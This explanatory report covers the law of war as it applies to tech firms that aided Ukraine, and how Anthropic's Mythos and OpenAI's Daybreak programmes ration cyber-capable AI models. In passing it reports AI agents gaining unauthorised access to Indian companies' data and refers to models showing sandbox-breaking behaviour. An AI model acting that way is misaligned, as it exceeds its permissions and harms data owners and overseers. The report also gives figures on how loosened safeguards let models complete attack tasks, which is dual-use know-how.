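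Amazon's service is not ready either. *Amazon Leo clears Taiwan's NCC review, with commercial launch pointed at 2027* (Jing, 2026) reports that FarEasTone had cleared four of six regulatory steps by 19 September and that commercial service will begin in 2027 at the earliest. Chunghwa also plans a satellite dedicated to Taiwan. It had expected to start service in the second half of 2026, but UDN now reports a start in the second half of 2027.

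Choosing Amazon lets Taiwan avoid depending on Musk, but Amazon also does business in China and is one of the four companies that CSET considers most vulnerable to Chinese pressure. Amazon could probably withstand a Chinese threat more easily than Tesla, because it also has almost 400 manufacturing sites in India, whereas Tesla relies on one Chinese factory for half its output. Since Amazon is American, a U.S. president who wanted concessions from Taiwan could also try to restrict its service.

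OneWeb gives Taiwan a European alternative to Starlink. Taiwan's space agency also wants to build a network of more than 300 satellites with other countries, citing Starlink's disruptions in Ukraine, according to Aviation Week's *Citing Starlink Problems, Taiwan Pushes 300-Sat Multinational Network*. Taiwan would presumably have a say in how that network was used, but the network is unlikely to be ready soon, given how long Taiwan's first six satellites are taking.

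## What the law of war says about companies that help one side

A company that helped Taiwan would put its sales and factories in China at risk. A company that helps a country at war may also put its staff and equipment in danger, because the law of war sometimes allows the enemy to attack them. That law, also called international humanitarian law, applies to both sides whoever started the war. A separate, older body of rules covers neutrality, the status of a state that stays out of the fighting.

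### Neutrality binds states

The main treaty on neutrality in land wars is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), signed at The Hague. A neutral state must not let the countries at war move troops or military supplies across its territory. But under Article 7, it need not stop private parties from exporting arms, or anything else an army can use, to either side. Under Article 8, it also need not restrict either side's use of telegraph cables, telephone cables or wireless equipment, even if a private company owns them.

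Article 9 requires a neutral state that restricts these exports or communications to apply the restriction equally to both sides, and to see that companies owning cables or wireless equipment do the same. This is the closest the treaty comes to requiring a company to be neutral, but the duty falls on the state. If Starlink counts as wireless telegraphy, Article 9 read literally would oblige a neutral United States to stop SpaceX from serving Ukraine's army while refusing Russia's. American sanctions do the opposite by shutting out only Russia.

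The treaty also bars citizens of neutral countries from claiming neutrality if they commit hostile acts against one side or act in favour of the other, particularly by enlisting. Article 18 exempts people who supply goods or lend money from outside the enemy's territory, and people who provide policing or civil administration services. Selling security software to Ukraine from California seems to fit the exemption for supplies, and storing Ukraine's state registers abroad looks like civil administration. Running part of an army's cyber defence does not fit either exemption very well.

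Countries that armed Ukraine and imposed sanctions on Russia were no longer impartial by the standards of 1907. Lawyers who defend these countries rely on "qualified neutrality", the idea that a neutral state may help the victim of aggression without joining the war. In Zero Day's *Security Firms Aiding Ukraine During War Could Be Considered Participants in Conflict*, Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law at the University of Amsterdam, traced the idea back at least to the Second World War, when the United States supplied Britain more than a year before joining the fighting.

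Under the modern version, the UN Security Council would normally name the aggressor and call for action against it, but Russia can veto any such resolution. Six days after the invasion, the General Assembly passed a resolution that in effect recognised Russia as the aggressor. That resolution is not binding, so a lawyer who thinks only the Security Council can suspend the duty of impartiality could still argue that the duty applies.

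Michael Schmitt of the West Point military academy directed the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. He agrees that a company cannot violate neutrality. But he argues that the United States violates its own neutrality if it lets Microsoft use US territory to help Ukraine, and that Russia then has a legal right to prevent that use. He concedes that Russia, as the aggressor, would struggle to claim self-defence.

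Schmitt's argument is hard to reconcile with Articles 7 and 8 if Microsoft is only exporting a product or carrying messages, but it is more convincing if Microsoft's employees are helping to run Ukraine's military defences from an office in Washington state. In either case, the law does not require companies to be the "neutral digital Switzerland" that Brad Smith promised in 2017.

### When employees can become targets

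An army may not attack civilians, and employees of technology companies are normally civilians. They lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, a phrase that no treaty defines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, published guidance on its meaning in 2009. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, apply this guidance to technology companies. An act counts as direct participation only if it passes three tests:

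- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
- Direct causation: the act directly causes that harm, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
- Link to the conflict, which lawyers call "belligerent nexus": the act is specifically designed to cause the harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other.

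The enemy may attack civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, although adults do not break the law of war just by taking part. An attacker who is unsure must presume that a civilian is still protected. States and experts disagree about parts of the ICRC's guidance, including how long the loss of protection lasts. Under the guidance, an analyst who helps an army is protected again once she stops. Some critics would let the enemy attack anyone who helps repeatedly until that person stops for good.

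Most of these employees work far from the front. Even if an analyst in Seattle met all three tests, a Russian strike on her would also be an attack on US territory. As Greipl and colleagues point out, the UN Charter's strict limits on force would still apply.

They also compare makers of malware to munitions workers, who by the usual view do not take a direct part in hostilities. Employees who discover zero-day vulnerabilities do not meet the threshold either, even if their company passes the flaws to an army at war. Oddly, an analyst who removes Russian malware from a Ukrainian army computer might therefore become a lawful target, while a colleague who gives the army a way into Russian computers would not. The reason is presumably causation, since somebody else still has to turn the flaw into an attack and launch it.

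### When servers and satellites can become targets

A technology company's property is civilian unless it qualifies as a military objective, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets two conditions for military objectives. They must "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or neutralising them must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

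Who owns the object makes no difference. In February 2023 Ukraine announced that it would put its DELTA battlefield system on cloud servers abroad, but it did not name the provider. Chatham House had little doubt that Russia would see the provider as a valuable target. A server running DELTA would very likely meet the first condition.

The second condition may protect much of the cloud. When part of a network fails, the rest can often reroute the traffic immediately, so an attacker may gain no definite advantage by destroying one piece. Greipl and colleagues conclude that that piece would then remain civilian. This argument works well for a single Starlink satellite, since the network has thousands more. It would not work for an operation that disabled the whole network, which would give Russia an obvious advantage but also cut off civilians in many countries.

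Even if a company's equipment is a military objective, an attacker must take precautions to reduce civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. According to the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), the harm to be considered includes foreseeable indirect harm, such as the loss of essential services that depend on the same infrastructure.

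On 26 October 2022, Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official responsible for arms control, told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that the United States and its allies were using civilian satellites in the war in Ukraine. He warned that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may be a legitimate target for a retaliatory strike", according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia warns West we can target your commercial satellites* (2022). The Russian state news agency TASS reported the same warning. SpaceNews noted that much of Russia's anger in the preceding months had been directed at Starlink. Around the time of the Assembly's 2023 session, another Russian diplomat, Yermakov, repeated the threat and called such use of satellites "indirect participation in armed conflicts", TASS reported.

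Chatham House thought Russia's threats against private companies had "an arguable basis in international law", though they had so far been empty. A satellite that guides drones contributes to military action. But "quasi-civilian" is not a legal category, since an object is either a military objective or civilian, and Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects. A company's employees would not lose their protection through "indirect participation", because only direct participation removes it. Russia has reportedly jammed and hacked satellite services without destroying any satellites.

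### Three kinds of help

Google's Project Shield filters hostile traffic aimed at Ukrainian government websites. If a site tells people where to find shelter, keeping it online does not damage Russia's military operations, so the work of Google's staff does not meet the threshold of harm for direct participation in hostilities. The staff may not know whether the traffic comes from the Russian state or from criminals, which makes a link to the conflict hard to establish. Greipl and colleagues also question whether a DDoS attack on a civilian website does enough harm to count as direct participation. If it does not, it would be strange if stopping the attack did. Google's servers also remain civilian unless the army uses the site for its operations.

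Experts disagree about how the law treats a company that defends an army's network. Greipl and colleagues write that this could amount to direct participation in hostilities, and that sharing threat intelligence to protect a military objective might as well. Schmitt sees no problem with protecting banks, but thinks that defending military networks directly helps Ukraine sustain the war. This distinction is not obvious, since banks also help sustain a war. Gill told Zero Day that finding and removing Russian malware does not reach the threshold of an attack, even though it helps Ukraine's war effort. In his view, a company might reach that threshold if it gave Ukraine the IP address or location of a Russian system that Ukraine then attacked.

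Gill's threshold is higher than the ICRC's. Under the ICRC's test, an act can harm military operations without being an attack, and stopping a Russian operation against an army's communications presumably causes such harm. Much then depends on how close the employee is to that operation. A Microsoft engineer who writes a malware signature for every Defender customer is not acting specifically against Russia, but an analyst who removes Russian hackers from an army headquarters' network is much harder to distinguish from a soldier doing the same job.

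Microsoft told Zero Day that it had not taken part in any offensive cyber action and therefore saw "no meaningful risk of blurring" the line between governments and civilian combatants. That is too confident, because an act does not have to be offensive to pass the three tests. Recorded Future licensed its software to Ukraine for defensive use only, but it also gave Ukraine access to its threat intelligence, which could help Ukraine choose targets. Its chief executive, Christopher Ahlberg, was not very worried, because he expected Russia to go after the makers of Ukraine's rocket launchers first.

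Of the three, connecting an armed drone is the closest to fighting. The terminal on the drone is a military objective, whether the army or SpaceX owns it. The satellites also contribute to the strike, so their protection depends on whether attacking them would bring a definite advantage and on how much civilians would suffer.

The position of SpaceX's staff is less clear. An engineer who keeps Starlink running for millions of customers is not doing anything specifically designed to harm Russia. But an engineer who extended coverage to Sevastopol so that explosive boats could reach the Russian fleet would probably pass all three tests, because the connection would be an integral part of the raid. Musk said that agreeing to Ukraine's request would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit" in an act of war. "Complicit" suggests wrongdoing, but a country may lawfully attack enemy warships. Musk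 had more reason to worry about the legal exposure of his staff and satellites. Chatham House suggests this concern may also have influenced SpaceX's later limits on drones.

### The Red Cross's advice

Many companies seem to have entered the war without considering any of this. Mauro Vignati, an ICRC adviser, told a security conference in September 2022 that several firms he had spoken to were unaware of the risk. He advised companies to tell employees exactly what they may do, and to publish what kind of help they are giving so that the enemy does not mistake it for fighting.

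In 2023 an advisory board of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) issued four principles and 25 recommendations for countries at war, other states, technology companies and aid organisations (ICRC, 2024). The ICRC has also urged companies to monitor how customers use their communications, cloud and security products in war, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*. Microsoft, which does not open its customers' files, had difficulty monitoring how Israel's defence ministry used its products.

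The most practical recommendation is to keep military and civilian customers on separate equipment, so that an attack on an army's servers does not also destroy a hospital's records. Greipl and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always technically possible, that companies may resist the expense, and that some of the work has to happen before a war. They leave open whether the law already requires a country at war to separate its military and civilian data. An army might also object, because an attack on its servers is easier to justify if they are separate and fewer civilians would suffer.

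Governments are still working out a common position. At the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in October 2024, governments and Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations adopted by consensus a resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations in war. In July 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to agree on the risks that arise when armies use technology companies' services, and to separate military from civilian systems where feasible. By then, more than 100 states and other stakeholders had been consulted on a guidance document about the law of war and digital technology, but it had not been published. Six governments and the ICRC's president have called on others to attend a law-of-war conference in Jordan on 7 December 2026, according to the ICRC's *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment*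 (2026).

### Whom to help

The law of war generally places no duties on a company itself. Its employees must obey the rules, for example by not helping to attack a hospital, and states must try to prevent violations by people under their authority. But these rules do not oblige a company to help the victim of an invasion. Employees who defended the Russian army's network would face the same three tests as those who defended Ukraine's. The legal restrictions on serving Russian customers came from sanctions and export controls that particular governments chose to impose.

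The law of war has more influence on whom a company helps within a country than on which country it helps. A firm that wants to keep its staff and servers safe has a reason to protect power companies and civilian ministries before the army. Executives wanted governments to set clearer limits, but this is hardest to do for work on an army's network, where even specialists disagree.

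## Anthropic's choice of early users for its Mythos models

Microsoft, Google and SpaceX chose whom to help after a war had begun, but Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, had to choose in peacetime. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations early access through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

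### What Mythos can do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model took a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. It found them in every major operating system and web browser, nearly always without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

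Developers had already fixed these flaws, so outsiders could check them. For many others, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash lets the company prove later that it knew about a flaw without telling attackers now where it is. Until it releases the details, outsiders cannot verify the total.

Booz Allen, an American government contractor, said one analyst had used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). A review of that size had previously taken a larger team several months.

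Anthropic withheld the model because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block attackers without also blocking defenders, since both begin by looking for the same flaws. The company wanted to give defenders a head start, and in June it predicted that many other AI developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It had also privately warned senior American officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks much more likely that year, according to a report cited by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its*.

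### The first 50 partners

Anthropic named 11 outside partners in April: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are American, and five are among the 18 companies that CSET identified as having helped Ukraine. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

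The benefits extended further beyond the United States than this list suggests. When Apple fixes a flaw in the iPhone, it protects customers in every country, and a repair to Linux is also available to Russian and Chinese servers. Choosing the makers of widely used software was therefore a good way to protect many people with only a few early users. It did nothing for software that only one country uses, such as a tax system written by the government's own engineers.

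Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover partners' early use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, partners would pay by the amount of text the model read and wrote. They could buy access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so these three companies, all among the first partners, were also selling the model.

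### The test for new members

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. Many supplied power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware, sectors that the first group had covered poorly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they all met the same test, which was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

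The test favours large suppliers over small countries. An electricity company serving five million people falls far short of 100 million, even if an attack on it would be a national disaster. Anthropic gave the figure for "most" partners, so it was not a minimum, but the company did not explain how it chose among organisations below that figure. The test also covers only the harm an attack would do and leaves out its likelihood. With its exception for governments in "urgent circumstances", Google at least considered whether a country was in danger.

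New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. This was a sensible precaution, since a hacker who broke into a member's account could use the model too, but a bank can meet such requirements more easily than a small water company can.

Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close work with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source developers and the US government. It did not say whether American officials had proposed members or could reject them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic. Anthropic has not published a full list of members or its reasons for turning applicants away.

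### Which governments got access

Anthropic would not name the new countries either. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI beyond* reports that the Financial Times listed 14: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Neither Ukraine nor Taiwan was among them. The list may be complete if Anthropic's "more than 15" included the United States and Britain.

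A country could be on the list without its government being able to use the model. For example, the reported South Korean members were all companies, namely Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. Evidence that governments and public bodies could use it is uneven.

| Government or public body | Access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Before June 2026 | Press reports and an unnamed official |
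| United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) | From April 2026, with a gap in September | Press reports and the institute's published findings |
| Australia | Announced in June 2026 | Statement by its signals intelligence agency |
| European Union (ENISA) | Offered in May 2026, received by 10 September | European Commission |
| India (CERT-In) | November 2026 | Unnamed officials |
| NATO | Planned in June 2026 | Financial Times report |
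| Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea | Planned for organisations there in June 2026 | Financial Times report |

Before June, only the American and British governments had the model, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. Anthropic had reportedly briefed Australian agencies without letting them use it, while Australian officials were warning companies to strengthen their defences. The Australian Signals Directorate welcomed the June expansion, which it said included the government and private companies. This meant that at least three members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which also includes Canada and New Zealand, had access or a firm promise of it.

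Some American agencies found Mythos difficult to use. On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption, people familiar*, reported that agency technology leaders had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model or use it on their networks. Two weeks later, an American official said Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified systems during a government test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. By July, CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, was using Mythos to search government code, according to sources cited in The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government* (2026).

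The United States may also be using Mythos for cyberattacks. On 4 June the Financial Times reported, in a story relayed by The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying, to use the model for "offensive cyber operations" and had placed engineers inside the agency. If the report is correct, Anthropic has gone beyond the defensive purpose it gave for Project Glasswing and done what Microsoft promised in 2017 never to do. Other governments considering the model would have to decide whether to show their code to a company that helps an American spy agency.

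### Delays and refusals

The European Union waited longest after receiving an offer. In April it had no access, which led to calls for Europe to build its own model. After weeks of talks, Anthropic offered access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at a meeting in San Francisco in late May. The European Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reported that the terms were still open, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return.

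The two sides argued for months over the type and extent of ENISA's access, and the White House complicated the talks by temporarily restricting foreign use of Anthropic's models. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier, and Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that ENISA would not get that version.

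Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, was among the first organisations outside the United States to examine Mythos, but Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. American testing organisations had access, and British officials reportedly feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

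Anthropic did not publicly explain the exclusion. The American restrictions in June may have made it more cautious about foreign testers, but nothing published confirms this. The exclusion seems to have been brief, because the institute tested the model behind the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November.

India's finance minister told banks in April to take precautions against Mythos, months before the government could use the model. The government's computer emergency team, CERT-In, was reportedly a candidate for access in June but did not get it until the autumn. It then ran only small experiments because it was wary of sending sensitive government data to servers it does not control. "The cure should not be worse than the problem," ministry sources said in The Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos To Test*.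 The Indian Express reported that AI agents belonging to Anthropic and OpenAI had recently gained unauthorised access to Indian companies' data, which gave the agency another reason for caution.

India and the EU had the same problem, which was that the model has to read a government's code to search it for flaws, so the government must give an American company or its cloud provider detailed information about its own weaknesses. Ukraine's ministries took a similar risk when they moved their registers abroad, but Russian missiles made keeping them in Ukraine more dangerous. Governments at peace have more reason to hesitate, so some of the delay was their own choice.

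### The United States and its allies

Anthropic did not present itself as neutral. In April it named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, the same four countries that Microsoft names in its legal actions against hackers. It warned that AI models could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies" and called dealing with this a priority for democratic states. It wrote that "the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

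This language is much closer to a government's than Brad Smith's 2017 promise to protect customers everywhere was. Anthropic had some reason not to treat every government as an equally safe user. In 2025 it had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its tools to try to break into about 30 targets, with AI carrying out most of the operation.

"Allies" does not quite describe the countries Anthropic chose, however. India and Switzerland have no military alliance with the United States, and Smith used Switzerland as his model of neutrality. All 14 countries on the Financial Times list are democracies, so Anthropic's other phrase fits better. But many democracies were not on the list, and Anthropic has not said that being a democracy is enough to qualify.

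### From invitation to application

By August Anthropic had found a way to share some of the model's benefits without giving people direct access to it. It argued that the danger is greatest when a user can type any instruction and steer the model towards an attack, and much lower when the user receives only a finished product, such as a list of flaws with suggested repairs. On 21 August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers on its Enterprise plan could now use Mythos 5 in this way through Claude Security, a service that scans their code. A person has to approve each repair.

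The company also began working with security firms to build Mythos 5 into their own products, and offered $35 million in credits to groups securing open-source software. Like Google's removal of the traffic layer from its maps, these measures limit what people can do with a product rather than who can use it. They are imperfect, because anyone can copy an open-source program, and a list of its flaws is useful to an attacker even without instructions for exploiting them. Anthropic said customers would scan code they own, but did not explain in the announcement how it would check this.

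On 6 October it merged Project Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had until then given approved security teams fewer restrictions on less capable models. Anyone who qualifies can now apply for Mythos under one of three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

- Defense Access covers investigating attacks, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Organisations and individual researchers can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
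- Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 people, and the target is two weeks.
- Specialized Access adds tests of systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that banks use to pay each other. It is limited to 25 people per organisation, and Anthropic sets no target for a decision.

An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can apply to use a more advanced version of the model that Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April. The access tier greatly affects what that researcher can do. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, a model it sells to the public, on ten multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for ordinary users blocked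 all 50 attempts at the first instruction. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and the other 46 were blocked. With Red Team Access, 34 succeeded and none were blocked.

Anthropic now publishes the security requirements. Every applicant must use more than a password to log in and replace its access keys at least weekly. The two higher tiers also require background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic keeps data on how members use the models so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Keeping this data gives Anthropic a better chance of enforcing its rules than Microsoft, which does not open its customers' files, but it also made CERT-In nervous.

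The American government helps review every application for Specialized Access, the top tier. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier and do not need new approval for the models they already use. A foreign grid operator that wants to join them must satisfy both Anthropic and the American government. The published rules describe no such role for the government in the lower tiers, and CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* likewise reported joint vetting only for the top tier.

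The rules contain no list of eligible countries and no appeal process. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can reduce or withdraw access at its "sole discretion". An organisation that builds its defences around Mythos is therefore in a similar position to Ukraine with Starlink, though it knows some of the rules beforehand.

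Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high in severity. Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. Anthropic has not published the share that the partners fixed, so these figures don't measure how much safer anyone is.

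The newest version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that American public-sector teams could use it in GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work, if they passed the verification programme and met further conditions.

Organisations outside that group now lose less when Anthropic refuses them access than they did in April. Claude Security now runs Mythos 5.2 for Enterprise customers who have not joined the verification programme. The gap between Anthropic's restricted and public models may also be fairly small. In the company's own test on 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking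 behavior* (2026). For a security team that Anthropic turns down, the public model's safeguards are now probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of the best model.

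## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, OpenAI set out a different principle. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) stated that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI promised to use clear, objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and to automate the checks over time.

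OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February. At the launch, it predicted that many developers would soon offer models with strong hacking skills, including some that anyone could download. If so, keeping a model from a small company's security team would leave the team worse off and delay attackers only briefly. In April, OpenAI added that the risk depends on the model, who is using it and how much access they have. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic's early users were mostly large organisations.

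In the same post, OpenAI qualified the principle for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a new model trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse programs without their source code. Because the model was more permissive, OpenAI would first release it to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. The blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that people who had already proved their identity still had to apply separately, through a Google form, for the best tools.

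### How the programme works

OpenAI's models refuse some requests that look like hacking, and separate filters block others. Both can obstruct defenders, who often need to attack a copy of their own system to find out how serious a flaw is. Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, loosens these restrictions in stages. OpenAI offered the following levels at the end of November 2026.

| Level | Who can get it | What it adds |
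|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer whose plan includes the model | General models, including GPT-6 Astra, with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as analysing malware and checking repairs |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and use of GPT-5.6-Cyber for simulated attacks and writing exploits |
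| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with a further approval | A newer model specialised in security |

Blue and Red access differ greatly on the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. In one published example, a user asked for a tool that gets past a Mac's password store to read the browser's cookies, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it. The test consists of requests that ordinary models are likely to refuse, so the 2.0% figure understates how useful Blue is for everyday security work.

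Individuals can apply only for Blue, though OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Applicants must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and own a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. They then verify their identity, which in April required sending a photo of a government-issued document to Persona, an identity-checking company. OpenAI warns that passing every check does not guarantee approval.

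For organisations, Persona first verifies the business. OpenAI then runs its own "internal eligibility and suitability checks", according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, and decides whether to grant Blue, Red or both. The factors it considers include the intended use, the risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests through OpenAI's programming interface only from approved internet addresses.

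Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or use it to serve customers, although OpenAI has a separate programme for security companies that want to build its models into their products. Approval does not by itself stop OpenAI from retaining a user's data, so governments may hesitate to use Daybreak on sensitive code, as India's cyber agency did with Mythos.

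OpenAI is less clear about how users can lose access. Its main guides forbid malicious or unauthorised cyber activity but do not list the grounds for removing someone or describe an appeal process. The one firm condition they give is that existing individual users had to adopt a security key by 1 October 2026 to keep their access. OpenAI says applicants who fail verification get a notice with instructions.

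The guides do not list excluded countries either. But individuals need a paid plan, so anyone living where OpenAI does not sell one cannot qualify. Governments can apply through a separate form, but they cannot tell from the guides whether their country is eligible.

### From briefings to access

OpenAI began briefing governments in April. It showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 American cybersecurity officials at a closed event in Washington, according to UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*, which relayed a report by Axios. It was also briefing American states and members of the Five Eyes alliance. These demonstrations did not in themselves give anyone access to the model. The American and British government institutes that test AI models did receive it for evaluation, according to Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access*.

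Later that month OpenAI published a nine-page action plan that proposed extending the programme to federal, state and local government. TechInformed described the plan as an argument for giving advanced models to trusted defenders under tighter controls, rather than restricting them to a small group of approved organisations. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote in the plan of working "through democratic institutions and processes".

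American public bodies got the most generous terms. OpenAI announced in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (10 September 2026) that it would approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body for Blue at half the commercial price. They could also request Red at full price. The agreement, including the discount, runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028.

A week earlier, OpenAI had committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, such as water companies and community banks. According to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI would start in the United States and intended to expand to "partner countries" within weeks. It called the commitment global but wanted recipients to use the subsidised access within six months, which left little time for those who joined later.

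### Ukraine, NATO and European agencies

OpenAI offered Ukraine's government access on 23 September, limited to defending civilian infrastructure. It worked through the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which had appealed to technology companies in 2022. The BBC reported that access was free and included GPT-5.6 Sol (Stan, 2026, *Ukraine is already on the front line*). Baker's reason for helping was that Ukraine was already "on the front line" and needed support immediately.

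OpenAI's offer to Ukraine differed from Anthropic's choice in June, when Ukraine was not on the reported list of countries joining Project Glasswing. Jamie MacColl of RUSI, a British defence institute, told the BBC he was not surprised by the offer, because Western companies that help Ukraine also get valuable data from the conflict. He expected Daybreak to be useful but noted that Ukraine already had AI tools from competitors such as Google, according to Antena 3's *OpenAI îi dă acces Ucrainei, gratuit, la sistemul său AI*.

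On 17 November OpenAI announced it was also working with the NATO agency that runs the alliance's communications and computer networks. The announcement, *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, listed the EU's agency ENISA and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland as existing users. NATO had processed up to 300 billion tokens (the small units of text that models read and write) in a month. According to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026), the NATO agency's head, Dylan Browne, said studying this use would help the agency "evaluate competing solutions". NATO therefore seems to want to be able to change suppliers, an option Ukraine did not have with Starlink.

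Some of the European work has produced results that outsiders can check. Poland's computer emergency team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. MikroTik fixed them, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. ENISA and the EU's own computer emergency team reviewed 27 software projects, and the projects' maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. That review used models from several companies, so its results can't be attributed to OpenAI's models alone.

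OpenAI does not apply its limit on Ukraine's use to all its government users. NATO's networks include military ones, and OpenAI counts "defense organizations" among Daybreak's users. The legal risk of defending an army at war may help explain the difference. The limit will be hard to enforce where civilian and military systems run the same software.

### Automated checks and central choices

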